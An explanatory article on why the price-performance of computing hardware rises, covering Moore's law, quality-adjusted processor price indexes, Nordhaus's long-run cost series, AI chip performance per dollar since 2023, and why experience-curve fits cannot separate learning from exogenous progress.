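# What drives the price-performance of computing hardware, and what that means for the cost of AI compute

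## What price-performance means and the three proposed causes of its rise

The price-performance of computing hardware is the amount of computing a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. It has risen roughly exponentially for decades, across several generations of technology. This rise is one of the main reasons that computers spread from a few military and space projects to homes, phones and the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence. People who study the rise disagree about its cause. Some credit demand, arguing that computing gets cheaper as the industry makes and sells more chips. Others credit technical advances that would have happened regardless of sales, and a third group credits company and government spending on research and factories. These explanations lead to different forecasts of what AI compute (the computing that AI systems use) will cost.

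### Measuring computing per dollar

The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a movable decimal point. A chip's price-performance is its FLOP/s divided by its price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks this ratio, with prices in 2024 dollars, for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once and perform most of the computation in training AI models.

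The result depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to represent each number. Our World in Data counts operations on 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal places. Many AI calculations need less precision, and newer chips often run faster on shorter numbers, so a 32-bit count leaves out part of the improvement that AI developers see. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, accounts for this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores the same as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Epoch takes the speeds from specification sheets, which list theoretical peaks. A chip runs below its peak when it has to wait for data from memory or from other chips.

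When a quantity grows by a constant percentage each year, it also takes a constant time to double:

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

Here g is the yearly growth rate as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. With g = 0.49, the formula gives a doubling time of 0.693 ÷ 0.399, or about 1.7 years. Differences in the rate compound quickly. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) point out in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that performance per dollar improves 50-fold in ten years at 48% a year but only doubles at 8%.

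Economists often express a rise in price-performance as a fall in the price of a fixed amount of performance, but the two percentages differ. A 49% rise in performance per dollar is a 33% fall in dollars per unit of performance, because 1 ÷ 1.49 is about 0.67.

### Production cost, purchase price and rental price

"The price of a chip" can mean its production cost, purchase price or rental price. Production cost is what the chip costs to make. For a current AI chip, Epoch AI counts the processor silicon, the memory beside it, the packaging that joins them, some smaller parts and the units that fail during production. It leaves out research, software, data-center equipment and the seller's profit. Purchase price is what a buyer pays for the chip. Rental price is what a customer pays to use the chip for an hour, and it has to cover electricity and a building as well as the hardware.

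A chip's production cost, purchase price and rental price can differ widely, as they do for Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Analysts at the investment firm Raymond James put its production cost at about $3,320, a rough outside estimate reported by TechRadar. Epoch AI uses a purchase price of $30,000 for 2023, falling to $26,000 for 2025. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the rental price on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. At the higher rate, a year of continuous use costs about $20,600. Nvidia's later B200 also sells for much more than it costs to produce. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives an implied gross margin of around 80%, which means a selling price about five times the production cost.

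When the gap is that wide, purchase price and production cost can move in opposite directions. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $20,000. Over the next year, the manufacturer learns to waste less silicon, and production cost falls to $4,000. But buyers want more chips than the factory can supply, so the seller raises the price to $25,000. The chip's price-performance has risen by 25% if calculated from production cost, but fallen by 20% if calculated from purchase price. Both figures are correct, and demand can lower production cost in the same year that it raises the purchase price.

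The choice of price also affects comparisons between chips. Epoch values Nvidia's chips at their sale price, which includes Nvidia's profit, but values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, because they built the chips mainly for their own data centers. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, compared with an average of 1.4 trillion for all the AI chips sold at the end of 2025. Nvidia's profit margin accounts for some of the difference.

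### Why Moore's law is not yet a price

Moore's law, the best-known description of progress in chips, is about the number of components, such as transistors and resistors, on an integrated circuit, but it began with an argument about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) reasoned that adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, because the same piece of silicon in the same package holds more of them. Past a certain number, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to keep doubling for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 in 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

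A decade later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, found that the count had kept close to that pace, growing about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together make 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", largely the removal of wasted space between components. The newest memory chips had little wasted space left, and Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s.

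To get from a count to a cost takes two more quantities, which Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, sets out in an identity:

cost per component = (processing cost per area of silicon × silicon area per chip) ÷ components per chip

Moore's law concerns only the last term. Flamm notes that if manufacturers reached the predicted count by making chips the size of a pizza, the cost per component might well rise. Predicting a price trend therefore requires further assumptions. In Flamm's simplified example, components per chip quadruple every three years, each component shrinks to half its area (so the chip doubles in size), and the cost of processing each unit area of silicon stays the same. Cost per component then halves in three years, a fall of 21% a year.

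Actual prices, adjusted for quality, fell roughly 30% a year between 1974 and 1995. For memory chips, Flamm attributes the difference to designers packing cells so tightly that each generation of chip was only 1.4 times the size of the last. In the late 1990s prices fell more than 60% a year, faster than even generous engineering assumptions would allow. Flamm attributes much of the excess to temporary factors such as swings in demand and stronger competition. So even a correct account of long-run cost can be far from the market price for several years.

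Processing cost can also rise. Chris Mack, a specialist in lithography (the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon), wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that over the decade to 2015 the cost of finished silicon rose about 10% a year per unit of area, while the area of a transistor shrank about 25% a year, so the cost of a transistor still fell by about 17.5% a year. If processing cost had risen by more than a third each year, transistors would have become more expensive even as the number on each chip kept growing. A cheaper transistor also doesn't guarantee a faster chip. Since the early 2000s, shrinking a transistor has no longer made it both faster and more efficient, and designers have had to find other ways to get more performance from the extra transistors.

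### Demand, innovation and investment

Demand can lower cost through experience, meaning the total number of units of a product that manufacturers have made so far. A new production line turns out many defective chips, and Flamm notes that the share of good ones typically rises as the manufacturer gains practice with that chip. Wright's law, the hypothesis that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of experience, is the usual formal version of this idea. Demand can also lower cost through scale, by spreading fixed costs over more units. Thompson and Spanuth put the up-front cost of a specialized chip on leading-edge technology at about $80 million in 2018, so a maker has to recover $800 per chip if it sells 100,000 but only $80 if it sells a million. When orders drop, firms keep much of what they have learned but lose the advantage of scale as soon as their factories are underused.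 Expected sales can also have an effect before anyone has bought anything, because companies design chips and build plants for customers they expect to have.

Everyone in the debate agrees that better engineering made computing cheaper. Those who name technical innovation as the cause also claim that the advances would have happened regardless of the product's sales, because they came from general science, other industries or the physical possibilities of the material. Economists call this exogenous progress. Its simplest formal version is the time-trend model, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year no matter how much the industry produces.

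Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, argued in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* that the direction of progress is inevitable but its doubling time is not. He points out that exponential trends often began before anyone had noticed them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil traced calculations per second per $1,000 back to 1900, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and no industry plan could have set the pace for all of those. This is good evidence that Moore's law is more than a self-fulfilling prophecy among chipmakers. It is much weaker evidence against demand as a cause, since governments and businesses were buying calculating machines throughout. Kelly also concedes that money affects the doubling time, which is most of what is in dispute about the future cost of computing. He reports that IBM improved the density of its hard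 disks by about 25% a year for decades, then ordered a pace of 60% in 1990, when competitors were gaining on it.

Investment means spending on research and factories. Thompson and Spanuth cite $183 billion that Intel spent over a decade, and an industry estimate from 2017 of about $7 billion for one next-generation factory. Sales pay for much of this investment, but governments also contribute. Flamm describes joint research projects that the Japanese government launched with chipmakers in the late 1970s, and Sematech, an American research consortium with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Such public funding can rise when sales are flat, which is a reason to treat investment as a separate cause.

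### Links in a chain

These causes may also be stages of one process. Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle in which early customers' purchases finance improvements, the improved product attracts more customers, and their purchases finance the next round. Moore similarly wrote in 1965 that manufacturers could raise the share of working chips as high as was economically justified without new fundamental research, and in 1975 that they could keep reducing defects as long as the economic benefit justified the effort. On this view, the improvement was physically possible, and whether engineers pursued it depended on the expected payoff.

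If demand funds investment and investment pays for innovation, we can't sensibly divide the credit for rising price-performance among the three, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. It makes more sense to ask how the trend would change if one of them changed and the others didn't, for example if sales halved while research budgets held steady.

Writers on the subject have mostly considered extreme cases. The historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, observes that if the market for microprocessors disappeared, firms would have neither the capital nor the incentive to keep improving them. Kelly imagines that Soviet communism had won the Cold War and guesses that chips would still have improved exponentially, only more slowly. These views conflict less than they seem to, and neither helps much with likely changes, such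 as demand growing by half or shrinking by a third.

One such change is under way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Whether this boom makes compute cheaper depends on what mainly drives price-performance. If experience and scale do, production costs should fairly soon fall faster than they otherwise would. If investment does, the benefit should come later, after chipmakers have used their profits to develop new designs and build factories. If progress is exogenous, buyers will get more chips but the chips will not improve any faster, and they will cost extra while factories are full. The recent jump in H100 rental prices fits the last case but does not rule out the other two, because a shortage can raise rental prices while production costs keep falling.

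On the exogenous view, a slump in AI spending would not slow progress, and compute might even become cheaper for a while as sellers cut their margins. If experience matters, the cost of compute would keep falling, but more slowly. If investment matters, much would depend on whether firms and governments kept paying for research, and the damage might take years to appear because chips already in development would still reach the market. Thompson and Spanuth argue that the cycle of investment and progress can run backward. As general-purpose processors improved more slowly, people replaced their PCs every five or six years instead of every four, which left less new revenue to pay for increasingly expensive factories. But this sequence starts with engineers running into physical limits, so it is evidence that slow progress weakens demand and doesn't show how much weak demand would slow progress.

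## Price records: how fast computing has become cheaper, from mechanical calculators to AI chips

The longest record of how computing became cheaper comes from the economist Nordhaus (2007). *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* collects prices and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006.

### From clerks to personal computers

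Nordhaus measured each machine's computing power relative to that of a person calculating by hand. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has a computer power of one. For machines built before about 1944, he used the time they took to add, because almost all commercial machines did nothing else. For computers up to about 1975, he used a formula that combines calculation time, memory, word length and the speed of input and output. For later ones, he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs timed on different machines. To calculate cost, he assumed 10% a year in forgone interest on the machine's price, another 10% in depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, then added estimated operating costs.

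Nordhaus's index links different measures over a century, so errors could build up. As a check, a colleague timed a 1.7-gigahertz Dell on 1 trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The machine was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this test and 410 billion times by the index, which is close for an index that spans a century. The prewar data are weaker. Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12.

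Nordhaus fitted a separate trend to each decade after 1945. In ordinary percentages instead of his logarithmic rates, the trends are:

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Doubling time of performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
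| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

Before World War II, the best machines calculated 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, but the cost of a calculation barely fell, and the fitted decline is too small to distinguish from zero. A statistical test dates the start of the rapid decline to 1944, though neighboring years fit almost as well. By 2006, a calculation cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand (the conclusion of Nordhaus's paper gives a factor of two trillion instead). Nordhaus could not establish when or why the decline slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

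His measure of computing costs fell more than twice as fast as the US government's price index for computers between 1969 and 2004. One reason is that the index covered whole computers, and the parts other than the processor had probably become cheaper more slowly. In late 2005 a Dell desktop sold for $809, while the Pentium 4 inside it cost $218. The other reason is that government statisticians adjusted for a computer's components, such as its memory, but not for how quickly it did its work.

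### Price indexes that adjust for quality

The price of a typical processor is hard to track over time because the product keeps changing. Economists use two main methods to deal with this. For a matched-model index, they compare each chip model's price with its own price a quarter or a year earlier, then average the changes. For a hedonic index, they use a regression to estimate how much more buyers pay for a better chip, then calculate how prices would have changed if quality had stayed the same.

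Three ways of measuring price change can give different results for the same chip launch. Suppose a chip sells for $300, and a year later the maker launches one twice as fast at the same price and keeps the old chip's list price at $300. The matched-model index doesn't change, because the only chip sold in both years still costs $300. If buyers normally pay 40% more for twice the speed, the new chip would have cost $420 a year earlier, so a hedonic index of newly launched chips falls by 29%. Performance per dollar has doubled, so the cost of computing has fallen by 50%.

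A matched-model index works well when makers cut the prices of old chips as soon as better ones arrive, because the cuts then reflect the improvement. Processor makers stopped cutting the prices of their old chips in this way.

### Did processor prices stop falling quickly after 2004?

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, examined the price lists of Intel, the dominant maker of computer processors. Intel cut the price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within four quarters of its release, but did so for about 60% of those introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% of later ones. Over the same period, the fall in the official US price index for processors slowed from 48% a year (2000–2004) to 26% (2004–2009) and then 6% (2009–2013). Byrne and colleagues closely reproduced these declines with a matched-model index of Intel's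 list prices, which suggests that the matched-model method caused much of the slowdown.

They then built a hedonic index by fitting an equation to each pair of neighboring years:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first) + error

Here b measures how price rises with performance, and d is the change in the logarithm of price for a chip of constant performance. The index takes performance from the benchmarks of SPEC, a nonprofit that sets standard tests for computers. It uses only the prices from a chip's first four quarters, in case Intel was giving unlisted discounts on older models. By this index, prices fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, seven times the official rate.

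Flamm (2021) also used Intel's price lists in *Measuring Moore's Law* but reached nearly the opposite result. His regression controls for technical characteristics, including clock speed, number of cores (separate processing units on one chip), on-chip memory and power use. He found that prices fell about 50% a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004 and 35% a year from 2006 to the start of 2009, but only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

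The two sides disagree about what counts as a processor's quality. Byrne and colleagues argue that buyers pay for the work a chip does. Around 2004 clock speeds stalled because faster chips produced too much heat, and Intel found other ways to raise performance that technical characteristics capture poorly. When Byrne and colleagues replaced the SPEC score in their regression with technical characteristics, the estimated decline in prices slowed sharply after 2004. Flamm objects that features such as on-chip memory also affect what a chip costs to make, so a regression that controls for performance alone leaves out things that influence the price. He simulated a market in which the price of a chip of constant quality falls by $10, and a regression on speed alone estimated the fall at $75. The simulation shows that the bias can be large, but not how large it was for Intel, because the result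 depends on invented numbers. For example, clock speeds rise substantially between the simulation's two periods, whereas the average clock speed of Intel's new desktop chips barely rose between the late 2000s and the early 2010s.

A weakness of Byrne and colleagues' study is that only about half of the processors in the sample had SPEC scores, and these were the more expensive ones. Their average launch price fell from $415 in 2005–2009 to $210 in 2010–2013, while the average for chips without scores fell only from $207 to $170. To check for bias, Byrne and colleagues compared matched-model indexes for the two groups, which moved almost together. But they also argue that a matched-model index can't register a price fall that comes through new models, so this check offers little reassurance about the years in dispute.

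A simpler calculation gives an answer in between. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, divided processors' launch prices by their SPEC performance. Averaged over four benchmarks, the cost of computing fell 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year from 2005 to 2015 and 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. In their abstract, they date the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but their estimates also show an earlier one. Cost fell faster on tests that run many tasks at once than on single-task tests, because extra cores help most when programmers can divide up the work. For single tasks with floating-point numbers, cost rose by about 15% a year after 2015.

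Memory chip prices are a useful check because buyers mainly want storage capacity, so comparing chips over time depends less on judgments about quality. Flamm reports that export prices for South Korean DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose 2% a year until 2016. This is evidence that the slowdown was real. However, three firms accounted for 80% to 90% of global DRAM sales by 2011, so wider profit margins, rather than slower technical progress, could have kept prices from falling.

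Figures on production cost would help separate the two, but Intel's are inconsistent. In 2012 it told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by roughly 30% a year in the mid-2000s. In 2015 it reported declines of 12% to 18% a year for the same period. Flamm thinks Intel had probably changed its definition of transistor density.

The official index very likely exaggerated the slowdown, but the slowdown did happen. Even in Byrne and colleagues' data, the yearly gain in processor performance dropped from 60% in the 1990s to 29% after 2004. Flamm's figures for integer calculations drop further, from 58% in the late 1990s to 17% after 2005. Prices could have kept falling at their earlier pace only if Intel had made up the difference by charging much less for each new generation.

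### AI chips since 2023

The record for AI chips is much shorter. Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year rests on 24 chips and the 12 quarters from 2023 through 2025, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the total spending on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip i × units sold)

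Performance here means peak bit-operations per second. The formula weights each chip in proportion to buyers' total spending on it, so a chip that few people bought hardly affects the result.

Growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its Blackwell generation. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and by the end of 2025 Blackwell chips made up almost 80% of spending. A trend based on one slow period and one jump is a weak basis for a forecast, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its 2016 launch and has about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over roughly nine years, or about 49% a year.

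Epoch AI assigns most chips a single price for their whole time on the market, so the series doesn't reflect later price cuts or shortage premiums. It changes almost entirely because buyers switch between chips, sometimes for reasons unrelated to technical progress. For example, the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about 10% of spending in the third quarter of 2024, which lowered that quarter's average by about 8%.

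Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips near procurement cost, which makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. This affects the level of the series more than its trend. In the quarterly figures, the average for the Nvidia chips listed by name rose about 2.8-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, compared with about 2.5-fold for all chips.

### How the choice of measure changes the trend

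Other series for graphics processors show slower growth. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years, or 32% a year, citing a 2022 study by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu. Coyle and Hampton used the same study's data on 470 GPUs, counting 32-bit operations, and found that growth slowed from 39% a year in 2006–2015 to 21% in 2015–2022. These data leave out the gains from smaller number formats and give each GPU model equal weight, regardless of sales.

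*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only the product line that most AI developers use, from the mid-2000s through 2025. Performance doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit operations and every 1.67 years for 32-bit operations. For 64-bit operations, which scientists need for precise simulations, it doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the type of chip. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a chip and its memory, took more than three years to double. Release prices doubled about every five years.

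These are trends in performance, and rising prices cancel part of the gain. A simple formula combines the two:

1 ÷ doubling time of performance per dollar = 1 ÷ doubling time of performance − 1 ÷ doubling time of price

For 16-bit operations, this gives 1 ÷ 1.43 − 1 ÷ 5.03 = 0.50 doublings a year, so performance per dollar doubled about every two years. For 32-bit operations, the doubling time is 2.5 years, which matches Our World in Data's figure. These results are approximate because a trend fitted directly to performance per dollar could differ somewhat.

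| What the series counts | Source | Period | Growth per dollar per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-operations, AI chips weighted by spending | Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 16-bit operations, Nvidia data-center GPUs | Calculated from Del Sozzo and colleagues | mid-2000s–2025 | about 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit operations, Nvidia data-center GPUs | Calculated from Del Sozzo and colleagues | mid-2000s–2025 | about 32% | 2.5 years |
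| 32-bit operations, GPUs of many kinds | Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Memory bandwidth, Nvidia data-center GPUs | Calculated from Del Sozzo and colleagues | mid-2000s–2025 | about 7% | about 10 years |

Because arithmetic has improved more than memory for the same money, a developer whose calculations spend most of their time waiting for data has gained far less per dollar than one whose calculations keep the processor busy.

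Some choices push the estimate up instead. "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of Nvidia's progress, compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that this nearly doubles the apparent rate. Weighting can matter just as much. Coyle and Hampton combined ordinary processors and GPUs into one index and had to guess how quickly GPUs' share of computing had grown from 1% in 2006. Computing per dollar improved by about 4% a year from 2015 to 2022 if that share grew by 10% a year, and by 21% a year if it grew by 30%.

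### What the timing can show about causes

Price records can rule out the simplest versions of some explanations. The time-trend model assumes that cost falls at a single fixed rate. This does not fit Nordhaus's series, in which cost barely fell for almost a century and then fell by between 19% and 52% a year. The model could be revised to start a new trend with each new technology, but its defenders would then have to explain why the fast decline began in the 1940s.

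The early decades also fit poorly with the idea that computing gets cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had made about 8,200 calculating machines by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, which is almost seven doublings of cumulative production. If each doubling had lowered the cost of a calculation by 20%, the cost would have fallen by more than three-quarters, but it fell by nowhere near that much. Factories may well have learned to make calculators more cheaply, but this would have had little effect on the cost of a calculation, which also included the labor of a clerk entering every number.

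At later turning points, several possible causes changed together. In the 1940s, electronic parts replaced mechanical ones, and military users wanted to calculate things such as the paths of shells. In the mid-1990s, chipmakers began to introduce a new process node (a generation of manufacturing technology) every two years instead of every three. Flamm calculates that this alone would make transistor costs fall by almost 30% a year instead of 21%. He also links the faster pace to an industry-wide effort to coordinate research, so the change could be evidence for either innovation or investment as a cause.

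The slowdown after 2004 is easier to interpret, because clock speeds stalled as soon as chips reached a physical limit on heat. Even so, Flamm notes that a slower fall in processor prices could reflect slower improvement in manufacturing technology, Intel passing on less of its savings, or both.

The AI boom is weak evidence on whether demand lowers the cost of computing. Spending on AI chips rose about sevenfold between early 2023 and mid-2024, by Epoch AI's figures, while performance per dollar hardly improved. But the performance-per-dollar series uses one fixed price for most chips, so it couldn't have shown a fall in production cost. Performance per dollar jumped later, with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia had to design those chips before it could sell them, so their sales can't have caused the improvement, although the expectation of those sales may have.

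## Models of falling cost, and why a correlation cannot choose between them

As computing became cheaper, manufacturers also made far more of it, so a chart of its cost against experience (cumulative production) slopes steadily downward. The consulting firm BCG based its idea of an "experience curve" on evidence from semiconductors, according to its paper *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*. The same slope can appear even when experience has no effect on cost, so it is not a reliable measure of how much demand lowers cost.

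### The two laws as formulas

In the time-trend model, cost depends only on the date:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

Here B is the starting cost, t is time in years, e is the constant 2.718… and m is the continuous rate of decline. Cost falls by a fraction 1 − e^(−m) each year, so m = 0.2 means a fall of 18% a year.

In Wright's law, cost depends only on experience, written Z:

cost = B × Z^(−b)

B is now the cost of the first unit, and b is the learning exponent. When experience doubles, cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). The percentage fall in cost per doubling, called the learning rate, is therefore:

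learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, so the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th. Taking logarithms turns Wright's law into a straight line, ln(cost) = ln B − b × ln Z, and researchers usually estimate b by fitting such a line to past data.

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, published this relationship in 1936 after studying the cost of airframes. He did not call it a learning curve. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that only one of Wright's three explanations clearly involves an organization learning from experience. The others could equally be economies of scale. BCG later asserted that costs fall by 20% to 30% with every doubling of cumulative output, without limit. Thompson considers the link between cost and experience one of the best-documented patterns in economics, but finds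 too little direct evidence that learning causes it.

### When each law implies the other

Suppose that experience grows exponentially at a continuous rate g, so that Z = A × e^(gt). Solving for time gives t = ln(Z ÷ A) ÷ g. Putting this into the time-trend model gives:

cost = B × e^(−m × ln(Z ÷ A) ÷ g) = B × (Z ÷ A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m ÷ g. Conversely, if Wright's law is true and experience grows at rate g, cost falls exponentially at rate m = b × g. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the equation b = m ÷ g is known as Sahal's identity.

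The condition holds for most products. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found roughly exponential growth in experience for almost all of 62 technologies, and their fitted exponents lay close to m ÷ g. The match is also close for computing hardware, as these estimates from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show:

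| Product | Rate of cost decline (m) | Growth rate of experience (g) | m ÷ g | Fitted exponent (b) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Hard disks | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 47% |

The cost of a transistor fell at a rate of 0.50 while experience grew at 0.58. Those two rates alone are enough to calculate a learning rate close to the 44% found for transistors, so that figure doesn't show that experience lowered the cost. The quality of the fit doesn't settle which model is right either. Wright's law explains the yearly changes in cost slightly better for transistors, the time-trend model explains them better for hard disks, and for DRAM there is almost no difference.

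### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, combined the two laws with a demand curve to find out what the fitted exponent measures. The notation here mostly follows Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*. Cost depends on both experience and time:

c = c0 × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

The true learning exponent is b, and a is the rate of exogenous progress. If b is zero, this is the time-trend model, and if a is zero, it is Wright's law. Yearly sales, Q, depend on price, which the model sets equal to cost:

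Q = D0 × c^(−ε) × e^(dt)

Here D0 sets the starting level of sales, and ε is the demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. d is the rate at which sales would grow if the price stayed the same, for example because incomes rise or people find new uses for computers.

Now suppose that everything grows or shrinks at a constant rate, so that experience and yearly sales grow equally fast. Write p for the rate at which cost falls and g for the rate at which sales and experience grow. The two equations become:

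p = a + b × g

g = ε × p + d

Each rate depends on the other, because lower cost raises sales and higher sales add experience, which lowers cost again. Substituting one equation into the other gives:

p = (a + bd) ÷ (1 − bε)

g = (aε + d) ÷ (1 − bε)

The term 1 − bε reflects this feedback. If bε reached one, each round of price cuts would bring in enough new sales to cause another round at least as large, and the model would have no steady growth rate. Below that point, a researcher who plots the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of experience will find a line whose slope, ignoring the minus sign, is:

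p ÷ g = (a + bd) ÷ (aε + d)

This equals b only when there is no exogenous progress. Otherwise it exceeds b by a(1 − bε) ÷ (aε + d), so the usual method overestimates learning.

Suppose a chip's makers learn nothing from experience (b = 0). Exogenous progress lowers cost at a rate of 0.2, the demand elasticity is 1.5, and outside demand grows at 0.1. Sales then grow at 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. The slope is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, which corresponds to a learning rate of 29%, even though the true rate is zero.

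If the true exponent is 0.2 and everything else stays the same, cost falls at 0.22 ÷ 0.7 = 0.31 and experience grows at 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.57. The slope is 0.55, so a researcher would report a learning rate of 32% when the true one is 13%.

The error matters most when someone uses the estimate to predict the effect of a change in demand. Suppose that cost has been falling at 0.2 and experience growing at 0.4, with the same elasticity and outside demand growth as before. At least three combinations of learning and exogenous progress would produce exactly these data. They give very different answers if outside demand growth then doubles from 0.1 to 0.2:

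| Exogenous progress (a) | True exponent (b) | True learning rate | Yearly fall in cost so far | Yearly fall after demand growth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 16% | 18% | 21% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 29% | 18% | 33% |

The last column applies once experience is growing steadily at its new rate, which takes some years. Until demand changes, no one could distinguish these cases using past data on cost and production, however much they had.

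The no-learning case fits real chips just as well. With b = 0, an elasticity of 1 and outside demand growth of 0.08, the model reproduces the transistor figures above, because 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58. The apparent learning rate of 44% is therefore compatible with chipmakers having learned nothing, though the fit doesn't show that this is what happened.

### Reverse causality and collinearity

These errors have two separate causes. One is reverse causality. Cheaper chips sell more, so some of the correlation runs from cost to experience. This is easiest to see when there is no learning and no outside growth in demand (b = 0 and d = 0). The slope is then exactly 1 ÷ ε, which measures how buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 1.5, someone who mistook this slope for the effect of producers' learning would report a learning rate of 37%.

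Experience and time rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. This collinearity would be a problem even if buyers ignored price completely (ε = 0). The slope would then be b + a ÷ d, so exogenous progress would still inflate it, most of all for products whose sales grow slowly. Milk is an extreme example in the data that Lafond and colleagues analyzed in 2017. Its cost measure improved by about 2% a year while experience grew by less than 1%, which gives an exponent of 2.6 and a learning rate of 83%. That rate would mean dairy farmers learn twice as fast as chipmakers, which is hard to believe.

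A regression that includes both time and experience can separate their effects only if the growth of experience fluctuates. If experience always grows at 0.4 and cost always falls at 0.2, any values of a and b that satisfy a + 0.4b = 0.2 fit the data perfectly. The growth of experience also fluctuates less than the growth of production, because experience is a running total. Suppose production has long grown by 50% a year, so that the latest year's output makes up a third of all experience. If production halves the next year instead of growing by 50%, its growth rate changes by 100 percentage points, but experience still grows by 17% instead of 50%, a change of 33 points.

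Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this smoothing:

variance of experience growth ≈ variance of production growth × tanh(g ÷ 2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is always below one. For DRAM, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.14 for the yearly growth of experience, compared with 0.25 for production. The actual figure for experience was 0.13.

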